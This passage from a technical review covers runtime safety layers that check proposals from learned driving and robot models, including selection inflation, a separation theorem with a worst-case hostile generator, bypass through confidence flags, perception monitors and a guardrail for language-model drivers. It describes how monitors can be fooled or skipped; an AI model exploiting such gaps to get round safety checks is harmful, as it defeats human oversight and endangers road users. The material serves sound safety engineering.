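1. Can the vehicle follow the trajectory within its limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)?
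2. Does it obey stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stay on the drivable surface?
3. Does it keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users?

If the trajectory fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane and, for example, hold speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the network's proposal. The table gives the results in simulation.

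| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions, but the car more often drove much more slowly than the human had and fell behind. It helped weak generators most. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of data crashed far more often on their own, but with the layer their collision rate was also close to zero. Many of the network's errors had simple causes. It cut corners and treated buses as if they were the size of cars.

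A rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles still means one every 217 miles, although Vitelli and colleagues counted any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road's edge as a collision. Collisions occurred partly because the layer checked trajectories against predicted movements without fully allowing for prediction errors. In one failure, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. An RSS bound would cover such a speed change if it stayed within the assumed limits.

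The car then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated collision rate, 150 miles would produce an average of 0.7 collisions, so the drive was too short to confirm or refute that rate. The drive did show that the layer could run on a real car in dense traffic without taking over most of the driving.

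### What companies have built since

Designs differ in how closely they join the rules to the planner. *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* (2022) describes NVIDIA's Safety Force Field as a separate "panic button" module for an existing driving system. The paper instead builds the same calculations into the planner, so that the car drives consistently in safe and unsafe conditions and disturbs traffic less.

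*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from Nuro, another self-driving company, removes candidate plans whose estimated risk is too high and uses the learned policy to choose among the rest. If every plan is too risky, a recovery policy takes over. This is close to a preemptive shield, except that it relies on estimated risk rather than a proof.

In General Motors' *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) argues that adding constraints to an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into trajectories, improves safety but leaves the system hard to inspect and validate. GM's design therefore requires the network to produce outputs that engineers can read, such as a map and the tracks of other vehicles. Its guardrails "act directly on trajectories" and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins.

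Agarwal reports no test results, so the argument for the design is based on its structure. Readable outputs should make it much easier to find out why the car did something. But the guardrails can use a map and tracks that come from the same sensor encoders as the trajectory. If those encoders miss a pedestrian, the network may output a trajectory through the pedestrian's position, and the guardrails may fail to flag it.

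### Brakes that are about to weaken

RSS assumes fixed limits for the car's own actuators, but modern cars also have protection mechanisms that monitor for early signs of a fault and may restrict an actuator before it fails. If such a mechanism cuts the available braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car follows another at 20 m/s, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 58.8 m. A car that was keeping exactly the old safe distance is then 18 m too close.

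Hoffmann and colleagues' system reads the protection mechanism's internal state, estimates how long it will be until the mechanism acts, and adjusts the safety layer's RSS parameters beforehand. The car can then open the gap gradually. For example, driving 1 m/s slower than the leader for 18 seconds adds 18 m. Hoffmann and colleagues extended the inductive proof to cover the changing limits and measured that the runtime checks used less than 1% of the platform's processing capacity. They also demonstrated the system in overtaking manoeuvres in CARLA, a driving simulator. The system cannot predict a brake failure that occurs without warning.

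### People the car cannot see

At a junction where a building blocks the view, a hidden car could always be approaching too fast for pulling out to be safe, so worst-case reasoning is again impossible. RSS lets the designer assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, based on the layout and on who has priority. The automated car can then edge out slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle below that speed. Fail-safe motion planning, which keeps an emergency manoeuvre available, must assume similar limits on how other road users move.

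The same method covers a child behind a parked car, but the speed at which the car can pass depends heavily on the assumed pedestrian speed. The IEEE slides list measured speeds for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which average 1.8 m/s and reach 4.6 m/s, and a top running speed of 12.4 m/s. If a person steps out 3 m from the example car's path and the car must be stationary before the person reaches that path, it could pass at 7.8 m/s assuming the average crossing speed, 2.8 m/s assuming the fastest crossing speed, and 0.7 m/s assuming the top running speed.

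For pedestrians in plain view, RSS relies on right of way. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, so cars must be able to stop outside a zone around each person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a radius of only 50 cm for someone standing still, assuming the person speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate. This calculation assumes that the pedestrian also follows the rules and will stop in time. Most adults probably would, but a child running after a ball may not.

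### Blame and harm

On a road where cars have priority, RSS allows a car to pass people on the pavement at normal speed. If someone waiting at a red pedestrian light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS. The objection is that RSS replaces a rule about harm with a rule about blame.

The main reply is the fifth rule, which requires the car to take evasive action once another road user has broken the rules, if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says the car must even veer across lane markings if an object suddenly appears in front of it. But this duty starts only when the situation is already dangerous. A careful driver would slow down beforehand on seeing a person at the kerb staggering or looking at a phone, but the rule does not require the car to do so.

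Under RSS, it can also be unclear who is to blame for a crash. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s, and the leader swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. Even braking at 10 m/s², the follower needs 45 m to stop, more than many drivers leave on a motorway. RSS lets the follower assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the leader was too close to the stationary vehicle, the follower may hit it without having broken a rule, while the leader, who did break one, avoids the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible in this case.

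Hasuo regards clear responsibility as valuable in itself, because uncertain liability discourages manufacturers from deploying automated cars. That is a good argument for courts and insurers, but a safety case has a different purpose, and another person's fault does not reduce any factor in the risk formula from Hess and colleagues. A developer who uses RSS therefore still has to estimate how often other people will break the contract and how badly they or the car's passengers will be hurt when they do.

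## Making the guarantee independent of the generator

A safety case that includes estimates of how other people drive takes a long time to build, so a runtime layer is most useful if developers can retrain the driving model without rebuilding that case. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this is possible, and one common way of checking the model's proposals does not meet them.

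### Ten tries at a 5% test

Suppose the obstacle ahead of the example car is a row of bollards with ten gaps, all slightly too narrow. The driving model proposes to steer through one of them. The monitor measures that gap with some random error and wrongly accepts it 5% of the time. After a rejection, the model proposes the next gap. If the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor accepts at least one bad proposal in k tries is

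1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. Wan and colleagues call this selection inflation. Its size depends on how the errors are related.

| Tries | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

This effect can arise unintentionally, because many planners try again after a rejection and many robot models produce a batch of candidates as part of normal operation. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the usual procedure for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model samples N short sequences of actions, a learned verifier scores each one, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The system in *RoboMonkey* (2025) samples some actions from the model,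 fits a probability distribution to them, and draws further candidates from it with almost no extra computation.

Limiting the number of proposals does not solve the problem, because selection can also happen inside the generator. If the driving model reads the gaps from the same camera image as the monitor, it may propose the gap that looks widest. The probability of a wrong acceptance is then still 0.40, even though the model submits only one proposal.

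### Detecting danger is easier than choosing an action

A verifier that scores safety instead of task success still has to distinguish between candidate actions for the same moment. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms with 16 candidates per decision. Bolla trained six critics, neural networks that predict whether the robot is about to break a limit, for example by pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard. Five received the candidate action, and one received only the state of the scene.

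Across all the recorded decisions, the best critics gave a dangerous case a higher danger score than a safe one about 86% of the time. The critic that received no action did as well as any of the others, so the scores mainly measured how dangerous the situation was. Among candidates for the same moment, the five critics that did receive the action gave a dangerous candidate a higher score than a safe one only 55 to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

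Checking the candidates with an exact copy of the simulator worked much better, raising the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the two main benchmarks. But a real robot has no exact copy of the world, and the check was too slow even in simulation. It averaged 5 to 8 s when the first candidate was unsafe, while the robot needed a new decision every 0.25 s.

Bolla also found that in more than 40% of the cases where one model's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. Sampling more candidates therefore cannot replace a fallback. For this model, trying two simple fallback motions, such as lifting the arm, gave most of the improvement without ranking candidates.

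### Certifying a whole set

Wan and colleagues address this problem by certifying a set of actions instead of testing proposals separately. They call an action viable if it keeps the system within its safety rules and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. In each period, the layer computes a certified set, and only a proposal in this set may reach the actuators. The set is sound if every action in it is viable. Setwise soundness at level α means that the probability that the set contains any nonviable action is at most α.

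For the example car at 10 m/s and a gap of 11.2 m, the viable accelerations run from −5 to about +0.97 m/s². If the layer certifies exactly this range, it will reject any acceleration outside it, however many proposals the generator submits. If the sensors can only place the gap between 11.1 and 11.3 m, the layer has to assume 11.1 m, and the upper limit falls to about +0.49 m/s².

In the bollard example, to keep the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the ten gaps to at most 5%, the monitor must keep the chance for each gap to about 0.5%, assuming independent errors. The drawback is that a test this strict will also reject more gaps that are wide enough.

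### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues' theorem requires what they call the no-bypass condition, under which proposals can reach the actuators only through the certified set. If a proposal lies outside the set, the fallback takes over. The generator must also be unable to enlarge the certified set using unchecked information.

Software can easily break that last requirement. If a programmer saves time by skipping the check whenever the generator reports high confidence, a generator that always reports high confidence will control the car directly. Using the generator's suggestions to narrow the certified set is harmless, however, because removing actions from a sound set leaves it sound.

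The guarantee for a single decision is exact. Across all possible generators, the highest probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the certified set is unsound. The proof has to show that the first probability can be neither higher nor lower than the second:

- **It cannot be higher.** Only proposals in the certified set reach the actuators. If one of them is nonviable, the set contained a nonviable action and was unsound.
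- **It cannot be lower.** Imagine a generator that knows the true state and the certified set. It proposes a nonviable action whenever the set contains one, and some fixed default action otherwise. The default does no harm, because either it belongs to a sound set or the fallback replaces it. This generator succeeds in carrying out a nonviable proposal exactly when the set is unsound.

A guarantee for a whole run also needs a design-time certificate. This is an argument, completed before deployment, that the system stays within its safety rules if every proposal it carries out is viable and the fallback takes over only after a series of sound decisions. For the car, it would cover the dynamics model and the braking rate. Let η be the largest probability, for any generator, that this argument fails. If αₜ is the highest probability of an unsound set in period t, then over T periods

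P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

To prove this, suppose that the certificate holds and every certified set is sound. Each action is then either a viable proposal or a fallback that starts from a state where it works, so no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires a failed certificate or at least one unsound set. By the union bound, its probability is at most the probability that the certificate fails plus the sum of the probabilities that each set is unsound.

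The bound contains no term for the generator, so a developer can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety argument, even if the change happens during a drive and the new generator is hostile. But each αₜ has to hold in every situation that any generator could bring about, so an error rate averaged over last year's drives is not enough.

Setwise soundness is necessary for a generator-independent guarantee about which proposals the layer admits. Together with the certificate and the no-bypass condition, it is sufficient but not necessary for a guarantee against accidents. For example, at a gap of 11.2 m, accelerating at +2 m/s² is nonviable for a car whose fallback can only brake, but no collision occurs if the obstacle is a lorry that drives off in time. A layer that tests proposals separately may therefore have a good accident record, but that record may not hold if the generator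 changes.

### Where the remaining risk goes

The sum in the bound grows quickly. To keep it below one in a thousand over the 36,000 periods of an hour's drive, the αₜ values would have to average less than about 3 in 100 million.

Wan and colleagues avoid the sum by putting all the statistical risk into the state estimate. In each period an estimator supplies a range of possible states. With probability at least 1 − Γ, the true state stays inside this range for the whole run. The layer then certifies only actions that are viable in every state in the range. If it does this by a fixed calculation with no random element, the bound becomes

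P(violation) ≤ Γ + η.

A layer that instead judges actions by sampling possible futures adds another risk in every period. The range must also cover all the state variables together. If a system has 13 variables with independent errors and a 95% interval for each, the whole state lies inside the intervals only 51% of the time. The sensors determine how narrow a reliable range can be, which limits every layer of this kind.

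The older designs are special cases:

- **Simplex** judges one proposal per period, knows the exact state and uses a fixed switching rule. Only η remains.
- **A barrier filter** has a constraint that marks out the acceptable actions whatever the generator proposes. These form a certified set, which is sound if the state and the model are correct.
- **A shield** computes its set of safe actions from a finite model.

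Testing proposals one at a time can cause inflation only if the test is sometimes wrong. The monitor in Black-Box Simplex tests proposals this way, but a correct monitor never accepts a bad plan, so the set of all plans it would accept is sound.

The theorem covers a single gate between the generator and the actuators. Wan and colleagues warn that the risk calculation would need reworking for several gates on separate channels. This would apply, for example, to a car with one safety layer for steering and another for braking.

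### When an intervention leads somewhere unfamiliar

A new generator can still change how well the system does its task and how often the fallback acts. A poor generator is safe behind a sound safety layer, but it may never finish the task. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that an unsafe policy can trigger corrections so frequent or large that the machine drifts far from the intended behaviour.

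Generators that learn from human demonstrations are especially vulnerable to corrections. A correction can push the robot into a position absent from the demonstrations, where the generator's next proposals are likely to be worse. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) addresses this problem for diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements.

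Their filter changes the robot's speed but not its path. It turns the proposed movements into a trajectory and adds a stopping motion along the same path. It then computes reachable sets to check whether the robot could touch a person while moving, or touch them too hard in tasks that involve contact. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

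In one experiment, a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the path-consistent filter and in 43% with a barrier filter, which often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. Across four tests, one of them with a vision-language-action model, success averaged 80% with the path-consistent filter and 79% with no filter. The robot never broke a safety limit with the path-consistent filter, but with no filter it broke one in every trial and was in violation 56% of the time.

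These results are strong for a filter around an existing type of model, but they depend partly on how the researchers built the generator. Its inputs were camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a robot that had slowed down or stopped produced much the same inputs as in training. The safety proof also assumes limits on measurement error and on how fast people move. Stopping on the path works best when the person soon moves away. With a stationary obstacle, the example car would stay where it stopped until the generator proposed a way round, and Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

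### Training with the layer and running without it

Developers can also reduce interventions by training the generator with the same safety layer it will use in operation. The generator can then learn to account for the layer's corrections, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and the method depends on using the same filter in training and in operation. One filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the machine's dynamics and the failure set stay the same, according to Oh and colleagues.

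Their proof that this does not reduce long-run performance requires a perfect filter. In *FAITH*, the policy also adapts to a filter during training, but the filter is a learned approximation, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover the deployed controller.

A generator that trains behind a safety layer may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this in a simulated navigation task. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. The table gives success rates for generators that trained behind a layer, some of which also received a penalty when the layer intervened.

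| Task | Penalty in training | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Yang and colleagues) | No | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Pendulum (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Yes | 73% | 46% |
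| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions (Hamilton and colleagues) | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the navigation task, a generator trained with no safety measures succeeded 51.4% of the time. One trained with the layer but no penalty did worse than that when run without the layer, probably because the layer had corrected every dangerous action during training, so the generator never experienced a collision. Generators learned caution mainly from the penalty. One trained with the penalty but no layer succeeded 91.9% of the time, almost as often as one trained with both (92.7%).

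Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a runtime filter. It walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk towards them, and it climbed steps 0.3 m high. Running without the filter is useful for robots with little computing power and noisy sensors. But in the navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, so the penalty is better used to reduce the filter's interventions than to replace it.

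Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence forms only sometimes and varies with the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. A test of one trained model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if only the seed differs. The best results came from switching layers that use a precomputed safe set. These layers intervene only at the last moment, so the learner has more situations to explore.

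The separation theorem lets developers replace the generator without redoing the safety argument if they keep the same layer. If they replace the layer, they need a new safety argument and must retest whether the generator can still do its job.

### One guardrail for several language models

Language models can also act as generators. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a safety layer called ReGuard for language models that steer a simulated car. The models receive a written description of the car's position and the obstacles, and choose one of a few steering commands. ReGuard is also a small language model. It learned by trial and error to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability value function from text, with the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge as the margin.

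ReGuard protected three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, without access to their weights. With each model, the car reached its goal more often under ReGuard than under any other guardrail tested. When ReGuard did all the steering itself, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, by hitting something or leaving the road. A similar system with exact data on the car's position succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%.

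The same guardrail thus works with several generators, but it does not provide the guarantee that Wan and colleagues define. ReGuard's monitor caught only 56% of the commands after which its fallback would fail, so its certified set often contains nonviable actions. A system whose generator proposes more of these commands will crash more often.

Many guardrails for language models block an output without offering an alternative. Pandya and colleagues trained one such guardrail, based on Llama Guard, to predict whether the next command would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulated run ended whenever it refused a command, whereas a real car would still be moving. Pairing the guardrail with a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because it predicted only one step ahead and often flagged the danger too late for recovery.

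In another experiment, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering command, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who followed only advice that seemed urgent. The urgent-only driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. A layer that can only advise does not meet the no-bypass condition, because the driver still controls the steering directly and may ignore every warning.

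## Perception errors and unfamiliar conditions

A safety layer that fully controls the actuators can still let a car crash if its information about the road is wrong. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) observe that traditional safety monitors often rely on the state estimate being correct, although in many modern machines a neural network produces it.

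As with General Motors' guardrails, one error can corrupt the input to both the generator and the monitor if the same network supplies it. A barrier function or a stored braking plan doesn't help the example car if the obstacle is missing from the state estimate.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system had not detected a large object in its path, twice a lorry and once a crash cushion. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. A monitor would share errors of this kind with the generator, though they were not necessarily the cause of each crash.

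Reading the raw sensors directly also has drawbacks. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, and a car that stops for everything it senses is hardly usable. Camera pixels contain the missing information, but extracting it takes a learned model.

### Acting on every state the sensors allow

Instead of relying on a single state estimate, the safety layer can use a range of possible states, called a confidence set, and certify only the actions that are viable in all of them, as in Wan and colleagues' design.

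Suppose the sensors put the example car 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. If both measurements were exact, the monitor would accept +2 m/s², which needs a gap of 11.41 m. If the gap may be off by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.3 m/s, the worst possible state is a gap of 11.5 m and a speed of 10.3 m/s. Even holding that speed for one period would need a gap of 11.64 m, so the layer accepts only braking at about 0.7 m/s² or harder.

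The set must contain the true values of all the variables at once. If 13 variables each have a separate 95% interval and their errors are independent, the intervals cover the whole state only 51% of the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Wan and colleagues give a correction that divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the variables and works however the errors are related. Each interval then needs about 99.6% coverage. For normally distributed errors, this increases the half-width from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations, which makes each interval about 47% wider.

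The set also has to contain the true state for the whole drive, which makes it even wider. A wider set makes the layer more restrictive but not less safe, because any action the layer allows has to be safe in more states. Better sensors shrink the set, which gives the generator more freedom.

### Bounding an attack on the camera

An adversarial attack slightly alters a network's input so that the network gives a wrong answer. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates a set of possible states for a machine whose camera is under such an attack.

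If an attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount, the true image must lie within that distance of the received one. A verification tool computes upper and lower limits on the network's output over all the images in this range. Widening these limits by the network's known maximum error gives a box that contains the true state. The tool only calculates how far the output can move, so nobody has to define which images show an aircraft 3 m left of the centreline.

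The filter accepts an action if the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V would stay non-negative afterwards for every state in the box and every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest worst-case value of V.

The proof holds even when part of the box lies outside the safe set and no action is safe for every state in the box. It assumes a single control input, such as steering, and a box small enough that near the edge of the safe set the same steering direction improves safety in every state that could be in danger. The true state is in the safe set, so some steering angle keeps it there. Full steering in the safe direction is at least as good as that angle, so it does too. If the box stretched across the whole runway, with danger on both sides, no single direction would improve safety in every endangered state, and the proof would fail. The filter therefore has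 to check the size of the box while it runs.

Rober and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. The attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images. For about 3 m of the route, the box extended beyond the safe set, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Each decision took about 0.03 s.

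The images had only 8 × 16 pixels and the aircraft had three state variables. The value function still needs a grid, so the method is still limited to about six variables. The bound on the attack is also a guess about how much an attacker can change each pixel. Ferreira and colleagues mention attacks that use lines painted on a road to imitate lane markings. The paint changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a small limit on every pixel does not cover these attacks.

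### A second detector that engineers can analyse

A confidence set around a list of known objects does not help with an object missing from the list. To catch such objects, Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector that is simple enough to analyse, and brakes when that detector finds a dangerous obstacle the learned one has missed.

The second detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Its algorithm, Depth Clustering, compares neighbouring points in each vertical column of beams. On a flat road the line from one point to the next is level, but on an obstacle it rises steeply. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle. It does not identify the obstacle, because avoiding an object does not require identifying it.

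The algorithm uses no training data, so Bansal and colleagues could use the sensor's height and beam angles to calculate which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. It always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least px + q, where p and q depend on the sensor and settings.

This turns a rule about obstacles into a speed limit. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain for the lowest obstacle that matters, less any safety margin, a the braking rate and L the longest computing delay. The car must be able to stop within D, so

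vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D,

which gives a highest safe speed of

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

If the example car's detector is reliable up to 21 m and the delay is 0.1 s, the speed limit is 14 m/s. The limit falls in bad weather because lidar range shrinks, by Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A lidar that reaches 75 m in clear air would reach 7.5 m in haze, which would limit the example car to about 8 m/s.

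The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. An automatic comparison showed that it had detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the human label was larger than the object or out of place, and in ten the detector had registered one vehicle as several objects, so they counted no missed obstacles. This is a good result, but none of the scenes had rain or fog, and the same objects appear in many consecutive frames, so they provide much less evidence than 7,565 independent tests would.

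The team then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 m. In a third of them, they deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output. These runs had the same outcomes below the calculated speed limit of 17.7 m/s as runs in which the car braked from the first moment, which is the best any safety layer could do, but they had more collisions above that limit.

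The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also assumes that the laser beams return, which smoke or a very absorbent surface can prevent. The analysis leaves out false alarms, so it gives no limit on how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

The second detector has no information about lanes, so the safety layer may brake hard for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection to avoid this. The layer still brakes for an obstacle in the autonomous vehicle's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane.

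Designers normally forbid a safety layer from borrowing functions in this way. Bansal and colleagues draw the information flow as a graph and allow borrowing only if no path connects the borrowed function with the function being checked. For example, a layer that checks obstacle detection may borrow lane detection if neither function uses the other's output. It may not borrow a preprocessing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because an error in that step could affect both the detector and the safety layer.

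Tests of the design used the CARLA simulator. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each system ran each task ten times.

| System | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle in the next lane | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided every time | Completed 10 of 10 routes | 10.5 s |
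| Perception Simplex | Stopped every time | Completed 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped every time | Completed 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The safety layer can also send the missed obstacle's details to the planner and request a new proposal before braking. With this method, and with a different planner in another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its own lane. Requesting another proposal avoids selection inflation here only because the theory assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action.

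Because Synergistic Simplex borrows lane detections, its safety layer is less effective when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane error alone leads to a dangerous plan 50% of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 80% of the time, and half of all lane errors also stop this safety layer from correcting obstacle errors. When both functions fail, the risk is 50% with Perception Simplex, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 90% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept this weakness because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong.

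The independence condition deserves more suspicion than it was given, because it rules out one function influencing the other but not a common cause affecting both. In the CARLA test, a single end-to-end model produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same sensors. If something causes an error in a part of the model that both functions share, the car may miss a pedestrian and misplace its lane at the same time.

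Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency brake that uses the median of the distances reported by a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's if there is no rain or snow, but the camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. If the true gap is 30 m and the radar, laser and camera report 29.8, 30.3 and 80 m, the median is 30.3 m, which is close to the true gap despite the camera's error.

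The median of the three distance readings is accurate to within a given margin whenever two of the readings are, because it cannot lie outside the range of those two. Engineers can therefore prove that the distance is right in dry weather behind a wide enough car, and test only the remaining conditions. The proof does not apply in snow, because the laser and the camera could both be wrong in the same direction.

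### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check for signs that the perception network cannot reliably interpret its input. Most research focuses on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds. A dog on the road is a novelty if the network has no category for dogs. Snow or a failing sensor changes the image but not the objects in it. An overturned lorry belongs to a known category but looks unlike the training examples.

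Some monitors examine the input. A common design trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images from the training set, then raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly. Other monitors record which units inside the perception network were active during training and look for new patterns. Others use the network's output, such as its confidence in its answer, but networks are often highly confident when wrong. Another method runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

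A network can interpret unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones, such as missing a pedestrian on an ordinary street. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

Ferreira and colleagues find that studies of detection methods use different tests and reach conflicting results, so they decline to say which methods work best. In one earlier comparison, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. A designer should not assume any detection rate without testing the monitor on the actual machine.

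False alarms matter as well. If a monitor checks the input every 0.1 s and raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand, it would stop the car 36 times an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the number of false stops but delays the response to a real problem.

Leaving the operational design domain can be easier to detect than an unfamiliar image, because engineers can directly measure some of the conditions that define the domain, such as rain, visibility and road type. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines such measurements with the output of an out-of-distribution monitor to estimate the current risk. It multiplies the rate of a threat by the probability that each protection fails under present conditions.

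Suppose something blocks the road once an hour, the learned controller fails to avoid it one time in 100, and the emergency brake fails one time in 100 when the road is dry. Multiplying these rates gives one crash per 10,000 hours. If heavy rain makes the brake fail one time in ten, the estimate rises to one crash per 1,000 hours, and the car can respond by slowing down or stopping. In 600 simulated drives, the risk estimates of Hartsell and colleagues correlated strongly with collisions, and each estimate took about 0.3 ms to compute. But multiplying the rates assumes that the controller and the brake fail independently, which may not be true if they share a perception system.

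Once the monitor raises an alarm, the car should carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. This manoeuvre also needs perception, which is then suspect. One answer is to stop within road that the car has already confirmed to be clear. At 10 m/s the example car needs 10 m to brake, so if the monitor takes a second to decide, the car needs 20 m of clear road in total. An accurate but slow monitor may therefore force the car to drive more slowly all the time.

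### The limit on ambiguous data

Wan and colleagues prove that when the available data are not enough to determine whether an action is safe, no safety layer can be both reliable and useful.

Take two possible states of the world and an action that is viable in the first but not in the second. For example, the car is 10.5 m from a dark shape at 10 m/s. If the shape is a shadow, the car may hold its speed. If it is a block of stone, the car has to brake now. Three numbers describe the layer's position:

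- α is the false-admission risk, an upper limit on the probability that the certified set contains a nonviable action when the shape is a stone.
- β is the lost usefulness, an upper limit on the probability that the layer refuses to let the car hold its speed when the shape is a shadow.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two states, the largest difference between them in the probability of any event in the layer's data.

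If the best available test flags 60% of stones and 40% of shadows, for instance, δ is 0.2. The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the shape is a stone, a certified set that contains "hold speed" is unsound, so the layer certifies that action with probability at most α. The layer's decision depends only on its data and possibly its own random numbers, so its probability of certifying the action differs between the two states by at most δ. When the shape is a shadow, the layer therefore certifies the action with probability at most α + δ. By the definition of β, that probability is also at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which proves the theorem.

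With a distinguishability of 0.2 and a permitted risk of 0.01, the layer can let the car hold its speed for at most 21% of shadows, whatever software the layer uses. To let the car hold its speed for 95% of shadows at the same risk, the layer would need a distinguishability of at least 0.94.

More observations can help, but slowly. For sensors with a linear response and independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of observations. If that limit is 0.2 for one observation, reaching 0.94 takes at least 23. At ten observations a second, that is 2.3 seconds, during which the car would travel 23 m. If the two states differ only in something that no sensor measures, δ stays at zero regardless of the number of observations.

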